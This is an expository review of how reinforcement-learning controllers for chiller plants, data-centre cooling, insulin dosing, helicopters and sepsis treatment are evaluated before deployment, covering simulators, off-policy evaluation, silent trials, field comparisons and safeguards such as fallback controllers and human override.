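# Reinforcement learning in industrial control and clinical decision support: the evidence demanded before deployment

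## What a learned controller is and what can be tested before it is switched on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Engineers have used it to run cooling plants, heating systems, chemical processes and robots, and clinical researchers have used it to recommend doses of insulin, intravenous fluid and blood-pressure drugs. Most machine learning produces predictions that people can later compare with what happened, but reinforcement learning produces actions, such as a new valve position or a new dose, and nobody can observe what a different action would have done. The people responsible for the plant or the patient want evidence before they hand over control, and most of the evidence they can get by then is indirect.

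### State, action, reward and policy

A chiller is a large refrigeration machine that cools water, which pumps then send round a building to cool the air. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER, a program that picks a new target for the water temperature every five minutes. DeepMind and Google built it with Trane, a supplier of building controls. It ran on two real sites, a university campus and a commercial complex with shops, flats and a clinic.

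The *state* is what the program observes at each step. For BCOOLER that was 50 numbers, mostly temperatures, water flows and which machines were running. The *action* is what the program sets, which here was twelve settings, including a target between 40 and 52°F for each chiller, pump flows and cooling-tower temperatures. The *reward* is a number that scores each step. Here it was the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes, so using less energy scored higher. The program is trained to raise the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over some period ahead. The return covers more than one step because some choices limit later ones. For example, the operators did not want a chiller to switch on and off more than once every two hours, so turning one off is a good idea only if the others can cool the building until it can be turned on again.

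The *policy* is the rule, usually a trained model, that maps what the system observes to the action it takes. BCOOLER's policy searched through candidate actions using ten neural networks, which predicted how much energy the plant would use over the next fifteen minutes and whether certain readings would stay within bounds, given the current state and a candidate action. Every five minutes, the program generated up to 100,000 candidates, discarded those with a predicted breach and chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after penalising candidates on which the networks disagreed. One time in twenty, it instead favoured candidates with more disagreement, trying a promising but uncertain action to collect new data.

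Before BCOOLER, hand-written rules made these choices. Those rules are the *baseline*, the existing controller against which the new policy must be judged. They are also the *behaviour policy*, meaning whatever chose the actions in the recorded data. This second role causes considerable problems, discussed later.

The same terms apply to drug dosing. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) uses the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, an infection that has begun to damage the organs. Every four hours, the policy chooses doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Each treatment has five levels, which gives 25 possible actions. The state is a summary of 47 recorded features, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. The reward is zero until the last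 step, when it is positive if the patient survives and negative if not. The behaviour policy is the way the physicians chose treatments.

Two differences from the chiller make this much harder. First, a plant's energy use can be measured after every action, whereas survival is known only once, after as many as twenty decisions, and it is hard to tell which of them affected the outcome. Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Prediction* that designers usually add short-term rewards, for instance for an improving severity score, but Gottesman and colleagues point out that a short-term goal such as a particular blood pressure may not track survival. Second, nobody lets a half-trained program experiment on critically ill patients, so it has to learn *offline*, from recorded data alone, without ever trying an action on the real system.

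### Why a good score in training is weak evidence

Training produces a score, normally an average return. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) treats that score as a measure of learning progress and adds a separate approval stage, which uses independent trial runs and calculates how much confidence they justify. The number of runs matters more than people tend to expect, because a policy that fails on average once in every hundred runs has about a 60 per cent chance of completing fifty without a failure. But more runs of the same kind would not solve the deeper problems.

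A controller's reward can omit things its operators care about. If the reward counts only energy use, for example, the best way to run a cooling plant is to turn it off. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) includes this case as the easiest task in its plant simulator, where there are no temperature limits and the optimal number of chillers is zero. Designers can add the missing concerns to the reward, as *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does with weighted terms for energy, building temperature and even use of the chillers. The weights then determine how the controller trades energy use against building temperature. Luo and colleagues instead wrote the concerns as constraints, 59 on the actions and 24 on later readings. They found that facility managers could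 tell at once whether a situation was acceptable, but had never had to list every rule in advance. The resulting list sometimes contradicted itself and left no permitted action.

The problem can be subtler in hospitals. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, gives the example of a reward based on length of stay, which can favour sending patients home too early. The set of available actions can also skew a policy's recommendations. When Gottesman and colleagues gave a policy control over intubation alone, it recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did, because that was the only treatment available to it. The excess disappeared once they added fluids and vasopressors.

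Recorded data also cover few of the possible actions. The hand-written rules at the chiller plants were deterministic, and many settings never changed in all the months of records. Luo and colleagues found that their networks could predict energy use well from the rest of the state, without using the actions at all. This would be harmless in forecasting, but a controller has to compare actions, so it cannot rely on such a model. The ordinary measure of prediction error did not reveal the problem. The team detected it only by changing one action in a recorded situation, holding everything else fixed and checking how the prediction changed. As part of the fix, they discarded the old controller's records, although there were about ten times as many of them, and trained only on data that BCOOLER had generated.

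The same gap had a more alarming effect in the sepsis data, where the learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. The data included no comparable patients who had gone without it, so minimal treatment had no record of bad outcomes and looked better than aggressive treatment.

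Finally, a policy changes the conditions it later operates in. If a new policy runs the water warmer than the old rules ever did, the building drifts into conditions that appear nowhere in the logs, and predictions there are extrapolations. Zhao points out that a predictive model has to stay accurate in a new population, while a policy has to stay accurate in the states its own actions produce, so its distance from past practice is a rough measure of how much of it remains untested. Conditions also change independently of the policy, as when mineral scale builds up in heat exchangers or a technician recalibrates a sensor and shifts all its readings overnight. Data are limited too, since a chiller plant yields only around 300 data points a day. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that the method's celebrated successes, such as beating champion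 players at the racing game Gran Turismo, came where a program could practise almost without limit and the task stayed much the same afterwards.

### Kinds of evidence, from the simulator to the live system

Zhao's paper proposes a six-rung "evidence ladder" for healthcare. It is a single-author narrative review of selected literature rather than an exhaustive search, so the ladder is an informed proposal, not a standard. The first rung is formulation, which tests whether the states, actions and rewards are faithful to the clinical decision, and the second is identification, which tests whether the historical data can support the comparison at all. The remaining rungs are estimation of the policy's value, stress testing under changed assumptions and patient groups, prospective study in the real workflow, and monitoring after launch. The ladder's main merit is that it puts formulation and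 identification before any score, since the chiller networks and the sepsis policy had both gone wrong at these stages. However, its fifth rung includes everything from silent running to randomised trials, which differ so much in risk that they need separate treatment.

Simulation is furthest from real use. A simulator lets developers run the policy for years of plant time, including heatwaves and equipment failures they would never stage in a real plant, and unlike any method that relies on records, it responds to the policy's actions. This is useful only to the extent that the simulator responds as the plant or patient would. The difference between performance in the simulator and on the real system is the *sim-to-real gap*, and only real data can measure it. Each run costs almost nothing, but building the model can be expensive. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of their plants,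 and they remark that the effort of making a physics-based model is hard to justify for an older building that lacks one. Developers still rely on simulators because testing on the real system is so slow. *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), a report on a robot-learning competition, concludes that trials on real robots supply the evidence that ultimately matters but are too expensive and too few to guide the many choices made during development.

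*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well a new policy would do from data recorded under a different one, rather than from a simulator. It most often does this by giving extra weight to past cases in which clinicians did what the new policy would have done. It exposes nobody to risk and needs little beyond access to the data, which must be part of why, on Zhao's reading, retrospective work dominates the field. But it relies on strong assumptions. The records must contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, which no statistical test can confirm, and they must include enough cases in which clinicians acted as the new policy would have.

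Gottesman and colleagues found that, of 3,855 patients in their test data, an average of only 25 had received treatment that agreed with the learned policy throughout. Even a policy that always copied the physicians' most common choice matched only 167. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted cases that would carry as much information as the weighted sample. A plain count of matching patients can overstate it, since a few of them may carry most of the weight. The matching patients also stayed for only about 15 hours on average, against 52 for the whole group, because shorter records contain fewer decisions on which the treatment and the policy could differ. With one standard estimator, a policy of never treating anybody scored highest because the patients who had received no treatment were less ill. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning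 for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), another sepsis study, omits statistical off-policy evaluation for similar reasons. A low estimate or a tiny effective sample is still a good reason to stop, but a high estimate is much weaker evidence for going ahead.

In *shadow mode*, the policy runs on live data but its outputs affect nothing. Hospitals more often call this a silent trial. A good example comes from a diagnostic model that did not use reinforcement learning. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On held-out past cases it scored 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On new patients, with the clinicians blind to its output, it scored 0.50 and flagged every kidney as obstructed. The team suspected that the new patients' younger age was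 the cause, but correcting for age barely helped. Most of the drop came from the file format, because the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the score to about 0.85, and a retrained model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial.

No study of old records would have caught that fault. Shadow mode is good at finding broken data feeds, slow responses and shifts in the population. It takes months of integration work but carries almost no risk. It cannot show how the system affects the people who use it. *High Time for Pathology AI* lists reduced workload and changed clinical decisions among the effects that shadow mode leaves untested. Shadow mode is even more limited for a learned policy. While the old controller runs the chiller, the policy receives only the states that the old controller produces, so it is never tested on the consequences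 of its own choices. Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, found 75 such evaluations published between 2015 and 2025 and no formal guidelines for conducting them. Most reported technical accuracy, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was clinically true at the time.

*Advisory mode* shows the recommendations to a person, who decides whether to act on them. At this stage, developers first learn whether anyone follows the advice, and how often the person sees a reason not to. Clinicians accept, alter, delay or ignore what they see, so the test measures what Zhao describes as a joint human–AI policy, whose outcomes depend on both. If doctors reject the boldest recommendations, a good result is little evidence of what would happen if they stopped rejecting them. The arrangement also assumes that the person has the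 time and information to catch a mistake. That may be true of six dosing decisions a day for one patient, but a chiller needs 288 decisions a day with a dozen settings in each, and an operator who had to approve them one by one would soon approve them without thinking.

*Closed-loop control* removes the approval step, so the policy's actions take effect directly. Developers seldom grant this all at once. In a *staged rollout* they widen the policy's authority step by step, from one machine to several or from mild weather to hot, as each step proves safe. This provides the earliest evidence from the policy's own actions on the real system, but it takes a long time and exposes that system to the policy's mistakes. Inferring from one stage to the next assumes that the stages are similar and that the policy stays the same. The first assumption is weakest for rare events and slow effects. The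 second did not hold for BCOOLER, which retrained its policy every day on all the data collected so far.

The most direct evidence is a controlled comparison on the real system. Comparing this year's energy bill with last year's cannot isolate the controller's effect, because the weather and the number of people in the building also change. Luo and colleagues alternated BCOOLER and the old rules daily at each plant for three months. They excluded the two hours after every handover, when the previous controller could still be affecting the results, and compared only hours with similar outside temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the commercial complex. Readings went outside their limits about as often as they did under the old rules.

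This is strong evidence about those two plants in those months. Trane had tuned the old rules beforehand, so the comparison, if anything, favoured them. But the tests fell between the warm and the cool season, and savings shrank in hot weather and under heavy load, when the machines run near full capacity and leave the controller fewer choices. The team also fixed software during the tests and had no time to test which parts of the system mattered. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the work as two live field experiments rather than a broad, durable rollout, which seems right. In medicine the equivalent is usually a randomised trial, since survival cannot be compared by switching a patient's treatment from day to day. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials and careful off-policy evaluation beforehand because randomised trials are so expensive.

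### Protection around the policy

Separate from the evidence about the policy are measures that limit the harm if it is bad: caps on its actions, alarms, a human veto, and a *fallback controller*, the conventional controller that takes over when the learned policy fails a check or an operator switches it off. Developers have often relied on these measures when they had little evidence about the policy, and BCOOLER is a clear example. The team had no accurate simulator and its records barely varied, so it decided whether to release each new model mainly by checking the model's predictions. For example, if the load is low and one of two chillers stops, predicted energy use should fall by about as much as the plant's history suggests. This check is sensible, but it does not estimate savings, let alone establish safety.

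BCOOLER therefore needed substantial safeguards. The plant ran on the old rules by default, and an operator had to flip a switch before it would accept BCOOLER's settings. The building's own control system could alter an action that failed its safety checks. The plant returned to the old rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action, and either company could end the experiment by hand. Simple hand-written rules decided how many chillers to run, a choice whose effects last for hours.

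Some of these layers are stronger than others. A cap on a chiller's target temperature holds whatever the networks predict, but BCOOLER enforced the limits on later readings by discarding candidate actions that its own networks predicted would breach them. If the networks are wrong about an action's effects, the filter is wrong too, and only the outside checks remain.

Safeguards also transfer poorly from industrial control to patient care. A building warms slowly, so a fallback controller that takes over within minutes can usually correct the error. Clinicians cannot take back a dose already in the bloodstream, and their veto works only if they notice the problem in time. Zhao argues that limits on average harm may be insufficient where a rare violation is severe. Zhao also argues that absolute clinical exclusions should never be encoded only as large penalties, because an optimiser can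 offset a penalty with gains elsewhere.

Safeguards do not show that a learned policy is beneficial, whatever the law in a given industry requires. A tightly limited policy with a reliable fallback may be perfectly safe and still save nothing. The fallback can also distort the measured saving. If it takes over during the most difficult hours and analysts count only the hours under the learned policy, they will report a larger saving than appears on the electricity bill.

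## Before 2016: simulators and the first field tests

BCOOLER learned on live chillers, but most earlier projects could not learn on the real system. A program that experiments with insulin doses can kill a patient, and one that experiments with flying a helicopter will probably crash it. Before deep neural networks became the usual form for a policy, developers therefore put much of their effort into modeling the patient, building or machine, and their case for going ahead depended on the model being good enough. One line of medical research instead ran experiments on treatment rules directly.

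### Virtual patients in place of animals

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood and into the tissues, so they have to inject or infuse it. Too little leaves blood glucose high, which damages blood vessels over the years. Too much can push it below 70 mg/dl, the usual threshold for *hypoglycaemia*, which deprives the brain of fuel. An artificial pancreas connects a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump through an algorithm that sets the dose. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulator that the universities of Virginia and Padova built to test such algorithms, usually called the UVA/Padova simulator.

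Each virtual patient is a set of equations that track glucose and insulin through the body. Glucose enters the blood from the liver and from digested food. The brain and red blood cells use it at a constant rate, muscle and fat use more when insulin is high, and the kidneys excrete some once the level passes a threshold. Infused insulin takes time to travel from under the skin into the blood, so a controller that stops the pump only after glucose falls may act too late.

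Virtual patients all share the same equations and differ only in the values of 26 parameters. The most important parameters measure how strongly insulin suppresses the liver's glucose production and how strongly it increases glucose uptake elsewhere. Ordinary blood samples are not enough to estimate all 26, because many combinations of values produce the same glucose curve. Researchers also need tracers, which show how fast glucose enters and leaves the blood. Visentin (2016) explains in *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments* that the only large group with tracer data at the time was 204 people without diabetes.

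The developers fitted the model to each of these people, then calculated each parameter's average and how the parameters varied together. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) describes how they used these statistics to create a simulated diabetic population. They kept the pattern of variation, changed some averages (they assumed, for instance, that the liver releases more glucose in type 1 diabetes) and drew parameter sets at random, so no simulated patient was a copy of a real one. They assumed a higher sensitivity to insulin for children and a lower one for adolescents. The resulting population had 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children.

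The simulator also distorts the glucose readings it passes to the controller by adding a delay, a calibration error and noise in which each error resembles the one before. Kovatchev and colleagues compared the simulated errors with those of 56 real sensors on 28 patients and found no significant difference in how often errors of each size occurred. This is a fair check on the size of the errors, but it does not test how long they last, which matters because a controller can cope with one bad reading much more easily than with an hour of readings that are all too high.

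The team checked the virtual patients against the spread of correction factors (how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose) in real patients, glucose traces from children in a monitoring trial, and traces from adults whose glucose researchers had deliberately lowered. In the simulator, a PID controller, which reacts to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change, gave a virtual patient too much insulin after meals, as a similar controller had done in people. The team could also simulate accidents too dangerous to try on people, and so estimate how quickly an alarm would have to work. When a pump jammed at its maximum rate with 300 units in the reservoir, a virtual patient who was very sensitive to insulin fell from 110 to 70 mg/dl in 37.5 minutes, while a very insensitive one took more than two hours.

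In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in testing control algorithms for the artificial pancreas. In April it allowed a closed-loop trial in people based on simulation alone. The algorithm was a model-predictive controller, which uses a model to forecast the effects of possible doses and picks the doses with the best forecast. It did not use reinforcement learning. By June 2009, according to the University of Virginia, 20 patients at three centres had tried the system. *In silico preclinical trials* (Patek, Bequette and colleagues, 2009) set out a standard test procedure meant to help other groups obtain the same permission.

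The FDA accepted the simulator only as a replacement for animal trials, and trials in people still had to follow. Kovatchev and colleagues argued that a large simulated population represents the differences between people better than a small animal study, which seems right. But they also wrote that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in people, and that it was premature to claim FDA approval for the simulator. Later work has often ignored the difference between acceptance and approval. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, one of many studies that tested a reinforcement-learning insulin policy in simulation, calls the simulator FDA-approved and then uses an open-source version with 30 virtual patients.

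### What the virtual patients left out

Dalla Man and colleagues state that the FDA had accepted both the 2008 version and its 2013 successor for a single meal only. Users could simulate three meals a day, but a virtual patient's parameters never changed, so the same meal and dose produced the same glucose curve at breakfast, at dinner and on every following day. Real people's sensitivity to insulin varies within a day and from day to day. Kovatchev and colleagues had acknowledged this variation but left it out because nobody had measured it well enough to model it. The simulator also left out exercise.

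A less obvious fault was that the virtual patients had too little hypoglycaemia, the main danger of giving too much insulin. Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014), in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces*, report that it was much more frequent in closed-loop trials. The 2008 model had left out a paradoxical effect, that insulin acts more strongly once glucose falls below a certain level. The 2013 version added this effect, along with glucagon, the hormone that prompts the liver to release glucose when the level is low.

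In the comparison, described in Visentin's thesis, researchers took 96 glucose traces recorded after meals in 24 adults with type 1 diabetes. For each trace, they gave all 100 virtual adults the same food and insulin and selected the one who matched it best. The real patients had 37 episodes of hypoglycaemia, while the selected virtual patients had 19 in the 2008 version of the simulator and 32 in the 2013 version. The 2008 version therefore missed about half of the episodes, so it could pass unsafe algorithms that it was meant to screen out.

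The improvement is real, but the test shows only that at least one of 100 virtual adults resembles a given trace. Finding such a match is much easier than predicting what will happen to a given person. The carbohydrate ratio, the grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, differed by 67 per cent on average within matched pairs. Visentin argues that some of this gap arose because the real patients' ratios were poorly chosen. More importantly, no single virtual adult could match one real person's traces for both dinner and breakfast.

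Later versions dealt with some of this. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018), in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal*, extended the simulator from one meal to one day by letting insulin sensitivity vary between meals and adding the overnight rise in glucose that many patients have. *In silico design and validation of a time-varying PID controller* uses a set-up that also multiplies each patient's sensitivity at each meal every day by a random factor, which lies between 0.6 and 1.4 about 95 per cent of the time. The simulator still left out exercise, as *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* points out. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* offers a rival simulator that includes it.

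Older versions of the UVA/Padova simulator stayed in use after new ones were released. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* used a commercial release with 33 virtual patients that still assumed no daily rhythm in insulin sensitivity. A claim that a policy passed on the simulator therefore means little without the version and the scenario.

### Thermal storage: a model first, then the building

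A commercial building can store cooling by running its chillers at night, when electricity is often cheaper, either to cool the structure itself (*passive* storage) or to charge a tank of ice or cold water (*active* storage). The controller has to set the amount stored before the next day's weather is known.

One solution is predictive control, which calculates the best schedule from a model of the building and is only as good as that model. Reinforcement learning can do without a model. *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control* (Liu and Henze, 2006) found that it could reach a near-optimal strategy this way, but that it learned slowly when there were many possible states and actions. Slow learning is a serious drawback in a building, because the building goes through only about one cycle of storing and using cold each day. Liu and Henze therefore combined the two approaches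 in *Experimental analysis of simulated reinforcement learning control* (2006), training the controller on a model first and then running it in a test building, where it continued to learn.

Liu (2005), in *Analytical and experimental comparison of model-based, model-free, and hybrid learning control*, reports that the hybrid controller cost less to run than conventional control but saved less than predictive control. Its performance depended heavily on the quality of the training model, and it needed extensive learning in real time to remove "false cues" from the simulated training. The hybrid therefore still needed an accurate model, as predictive control did, and predictive control could use such a model directly. Liu's more modest claim is that the hybrid was much easier to apply to a commercial building than pure reinforcement learning.

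The experiment was informative because it included a strong competitor. Against conventional control alone, the learned controller would simply have looked like a success.

### Helicopters: six minutes of flying

Helicopters, unlike buildings, cannot tolerate a bad control decision for hours. *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Kim and colleagues, 2003) described a policy for a Yamaha R-50, an unmanned helicopter 3.6 metres long that cost about $70,000. The policy chose four control settings fifty times a second, based on a state of twelve numbers for position, orientation and their rates of change. An earlier controller, designed by another method, had flown this helicopter in simulation but failed on the real machine.

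A human pilot flew the helicopter for several minutes while it recorded its state and the pilot's inputs. The team fitted a model to 339 seconds of this data and kept another 140 seconds for testing. To predict what happens next, the model fits a linear relationship to recorded moments that resemble the present one, giving the closest the most weight. It then adds random noise to reflect how much the real outcomes varied. The team built in what they already knew, such as the fact that a helicopter behaves the same way whichever direction it faces, so the program did not have to learn it.

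A model can predict the next fiftieth of a second very well and still drift badly over a whole second, because small errors accumulate. So the team also compared the model's predictions with the held-out data over longer periods. They worried in particular that real disturbances might persist, as a gust does, while the simulated noise cancelled out, which would make simulated flight too easy. They found that the real helicopter rarely strayed outside the range that the model predicted.

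They then searched for a policy with PEGASUS, which draws the simulator's random numbers once and reuses them for every candidate. Simulators normally draw new random noise for every run, so one policy may score better than another only by luck. They tested each candidate on 30 simulated flights of 35 seconds each. Without the fixed random numbers, the search found no reasonable controller.

The held-out data came from the same pilot, so they could not show whether the model was accurate in situations that the pilot never entered. The chiller and sepsis policies had the same problem. To address it, the program declared a crash and subtracted 50,000 from the score whenever a simulated flight reached a state with too few similar recordings for the calculation to work. This large penalty steered the search away from policies that relied on the model where it had too little data.

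The policy kept the real helicopter stable on its first flight, and hovered more steadily than a pilot trained and licensed by Yamaha. The team then retrained it to fly three manoeuvres from the hardest class of a model-helicopter competition, which it did "fairly accurately". The original reward penalised distance from a target point. Because a helicopter always lags behind a moving target, the policy might have flown too aggressively to close a gap that did not matter, so the new reward penalised distance from the intended path. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, extended the work to flips, rolls and two kinds of funnel. They again started with a pilot's flights, which they used to find both the model and the reward.

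These flights are good evidence that a model learned from a few minutes of data can be enough to design a working controller. Ng and colleagues report successful flights but no failure rate, so the flights don't show how reliable the controller was.

### Sequential trials: randomising the decisions

Doctors often treat a long illness in steps, for instance by starting one drug and switching if it has not worked after two months. A rule for choosing the steps is a policy in the sense used here. In the 2000s the statistician Susan Murphy developed the *sequential multiple-assignment randomised trial* to test such rules. It assigns treatment at random at each decision instead of only once at the start.

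Suppose a trial randomly assigns 400 patients, half to drug A and half to drug B. Patients who improve stay on their drug. Those who do not are randomised again, either to switch to drug C or to add talking therapy. If half of the 200 patients on A improve, those 100 have followed the rule "start with A, and switch to C if it fails", and so have the 50 or so who switch from A to C. The patients who improved on A had a one-in-two chance of receiving treatment that fitted the rule, so each counts twice. Those who switched had a one-in-four chance, so each counts four times. The weights add up to about 400, and the weighted average outcome estimates what would have happened if everybody had followed the rule.

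Off-policy evaluation applies the same weighting to hospital records, but there researchers have to estimate the probability of each treatment, which they know in the trial because they set it. The trial also assigns treatments at random, so unrecorded judgements about how ill a patient was cannot have influenced the choice. Much more of the trial's data is usable, too. The effective sample size in this example is 400² ÷ (100 × 2² + 50 × 4²), or about 133 of the 400 patients, whereas fewer than one patient in a hundred in the sepsis records matched the learned policy.

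The design works because there are few decisions, each with few options. The sepsis policy chooses among 25 dose combinations six times a day. If patients were randomised equally among those combinations, only one in 625 would match a given rule after two decisions. Doctors would also have to accept every randomised option as reasonable for the patient, which rules out most combinations in septic shock. Sequential trials are therefore much better suited to choosing between a few simple rules than to testing a detailed dosing policy, and researchers would normally compare the winning rule with usual care in a further trial.

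### The assumptions and how the developers checked them

The helicopter team assumed the aircraft would keep behaving as it had during the pilot's flight. They tested this on the held-out recordings, and the first flight tested it again within seconds. Liu and Henze assumed their model resembled the building closely enough to give the controller a useful start. Running the controller in the test building revealed the model's errors, and the controller gradually corrected for them as it continued to learn there.

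A sequential trial doesn't require a model of the body, but relying on its results means assuming that later patients and their doctors will resemble those who took part. Randomisation cannot show whether this is true, so researchers have to repeat the comparison elsewhere.

The UVA/Padova developers assumed that people with diabetes differ from one another in the same way as people without it, and that each person responds to insulin the same way at every meal. Their early comparisons with patients partly tested the first assumption, and they already knew the second was a simplification. That simplification was tolerable in 2008, when the next step was a short trial under medical supervision. It became harder to defend as researchers began designing controllers for weeks or months of use, and Visentin judged the single-meal simulator inadequate for testing them.

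## 2016 to 2018: Google lets software control data-centre cooling

Liu and Henze trained their controller on a model of a building before letting it run a real one, whereas Google started from sensor records its data centres had already collected. Between 2014 and 2018, its engineers progressed from a program that predicted energy use to one that advised operators, and then to one that controlled the cooling equipment itself. Google announced savings of 40 per cent and later 30 per cent, but published far less about how it measured them than it did for the later trials with Trane.

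### 2014: predicting the overhead

Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat, and removing that heat takes more electricity. The industry measures this and other overhead with *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), the total energy a building uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A data centre with a PUE of 1.12 uses 12 units of energy on cooling, electrical losses and other overhead for every 100 that reach the computers. Google's average fell from 1.21 in 2008 to 1.12 in 2013, but by then the improvements were getting smaller.

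*Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization* (Gao, 2014) describes a neural network that predicted PUE from 19 inputs, including server load, weather, the number of chillers and cooling towers running, and some of their settings. Gao had 184,435 records at five-minute intervals, covering about two years. The average error was 0.004 on the records he held back for testing. *Better data centers through machine learning* (Kava, 2014) announced this as 99.6 per cent accuracy, which is correct but flattering, because PUE cannot fall below 1. Even a guess of 1.12 when the true value was 1.10 would be about 98 per cent accurate. At a PUE of 1.10, an error of 0.004 is 4 per cent of the overhead, which is the part engineers can reduce.

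The test was also easier than it looks, because Gao shuffled the records before dividing them so that neither set would contain only old or only new data. For a test record from 2.05 pm, the training set usually included a record from 2.00 or 2.10 with nearly the same weather and load. The error therefore measures how well the network fills small gaps in familiar conditions. A controller also needs predictions for next summer, or for settings nobody has tried, and Gao warned that accuracy might fall where data were scarce.

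Field tests gave better evidence. The network predicted that supplying the server floor with water 3°F warmer would lower PUE by about 0.005, close to its average error. Engineers made the change for three weeks and compared the results with a year and a half at the old temperature, using only periods with similar server load and weather. PUE fell by about the predicted amount when the cooling towers worked alone, but not when the chillers were running too. On another occasion, electrical work forced the team to move about 40 per cent of a site's server traffic elsewhere for several days. They used the network's predictions and their own knowledge of the plant to find settings that lowered PUE by about 0.02 compared with the previous configuration.

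None of this was reinforcement learning. The network predicted the result of a change, and people decided whether to make it.

### 2016: recommendations to the operators

By 2016 Google was working with DeepMind, its artificial-intelligence subsidiary, on software that recommended cooling settings. *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes an *ensemble*, or group of neural networks, that predicted average future PUE. Two more ensembles predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the software could check its recommendations against the plant's operating limits. The system ran in advisory mode, meaning that operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out by hand.

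*Optimizing data center controls using neural networks* (Evans, Gao and colleagues, 2020), a patent that DeepMind filed in January 2017, describes one way to make the choice. The patented method may differ from the system Google ran, but it fits Google's public account. The program divides each setting into steps (a valve might open in steps of 5 per cent) and lists every combination. It discards those that the temperature and pressure networks predict will break a limit. Several other networks, each trained on a different random sample of the records, then predict the PUE of each remaining combination.

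Like the later BCOOLER, the program penalises combinations for which the networks' predictions differ. It scores each combination by adding a constant times the standard deviation of the predictions to their average, then chooses the lowest score. Suppose the constant is 1. Combination A has an average predicted PUE of 1.100 and a standard deviation of 0.002, so it scores 1.102. Combination B has a lower average, 1.098, but a standard deviation of 0.010, so it scores 1.108, and the program chooses A. When exploring, the program subtracts the same quantity instead, so A scores 1.098 and B scores 1.088, and the program chooses B. It can later retrain the networks on the actual results.

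The system is a form of reinforcement learning because it acts, measures the result and improves its next choice. Google's two announcements do not use the term, but Luo and colleagues describe BCOOLER's core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres.

Evans and Gao reported that the system "was able to consistently achieve" a 40 per cent cut in cooling energy, but they also wrote "up to" 40 per cent in the same post. They equated this with a 15 per cent cut in the PUE overhead. The two percentages are compatible if cooling made up about three-eighths of the overhead, since 40 per cent of three-eighths is 15 per cent.

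The saving on the site's total electricity use was much smaller than either percentage. Google did not publish the test site's PUE, but its 2013 company average of 1.12 gives an illustration. At that PUE, every 100 units of computing energy would need 12 of overhead, including 4.5 for cooling. Cutting the cooling energy by 40 per cent would save 1.8 units out of 112, or 1.6 per cent of the building's energy. That is still a lot of electricity for a company with many large data centres.

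### 2018: direct control

The operators prompted the move to direct software control. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the operators had learned from the recommendations, for example to spread the cooling load over more machines. Gao's 2014 paper explains why this works for cooling towers. The power a fan needs rises with the cube of its speed, so two identical fans at half speed move as much air as one at full speed for roughly a quarter of the power. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so the operators asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work.

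In August 2018 Google announced that the software now controlled the cooling directly at several data centres. Every five minutes it took a snapshot from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and whether the plant would stay within its limits. The program removed actions whose predicted effects were too uncertain, checked the rest against constraints the operators had written, and sent the best action to the data centre. The local control system checked that action against its own limits before carrying it out.

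Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

1. Continuous monitoring for breaches of the safety constraints.
2. Automatic failover to a neutral state if the software breaches one.
3. Smooth transfer during a failover, to prevent sudden changes to the plant.
4. Two-layer verification, in the cloud and on site, before an action takes effect.
5. Constant communication between the cloud software and the physical plant.
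6. Uncertainty estimation, so that only high-confidence actions go ahead.
7. Rules and heuristics as a backup when the plant leaves AI control.
8. Human override, available at all times and taking priority over the software.

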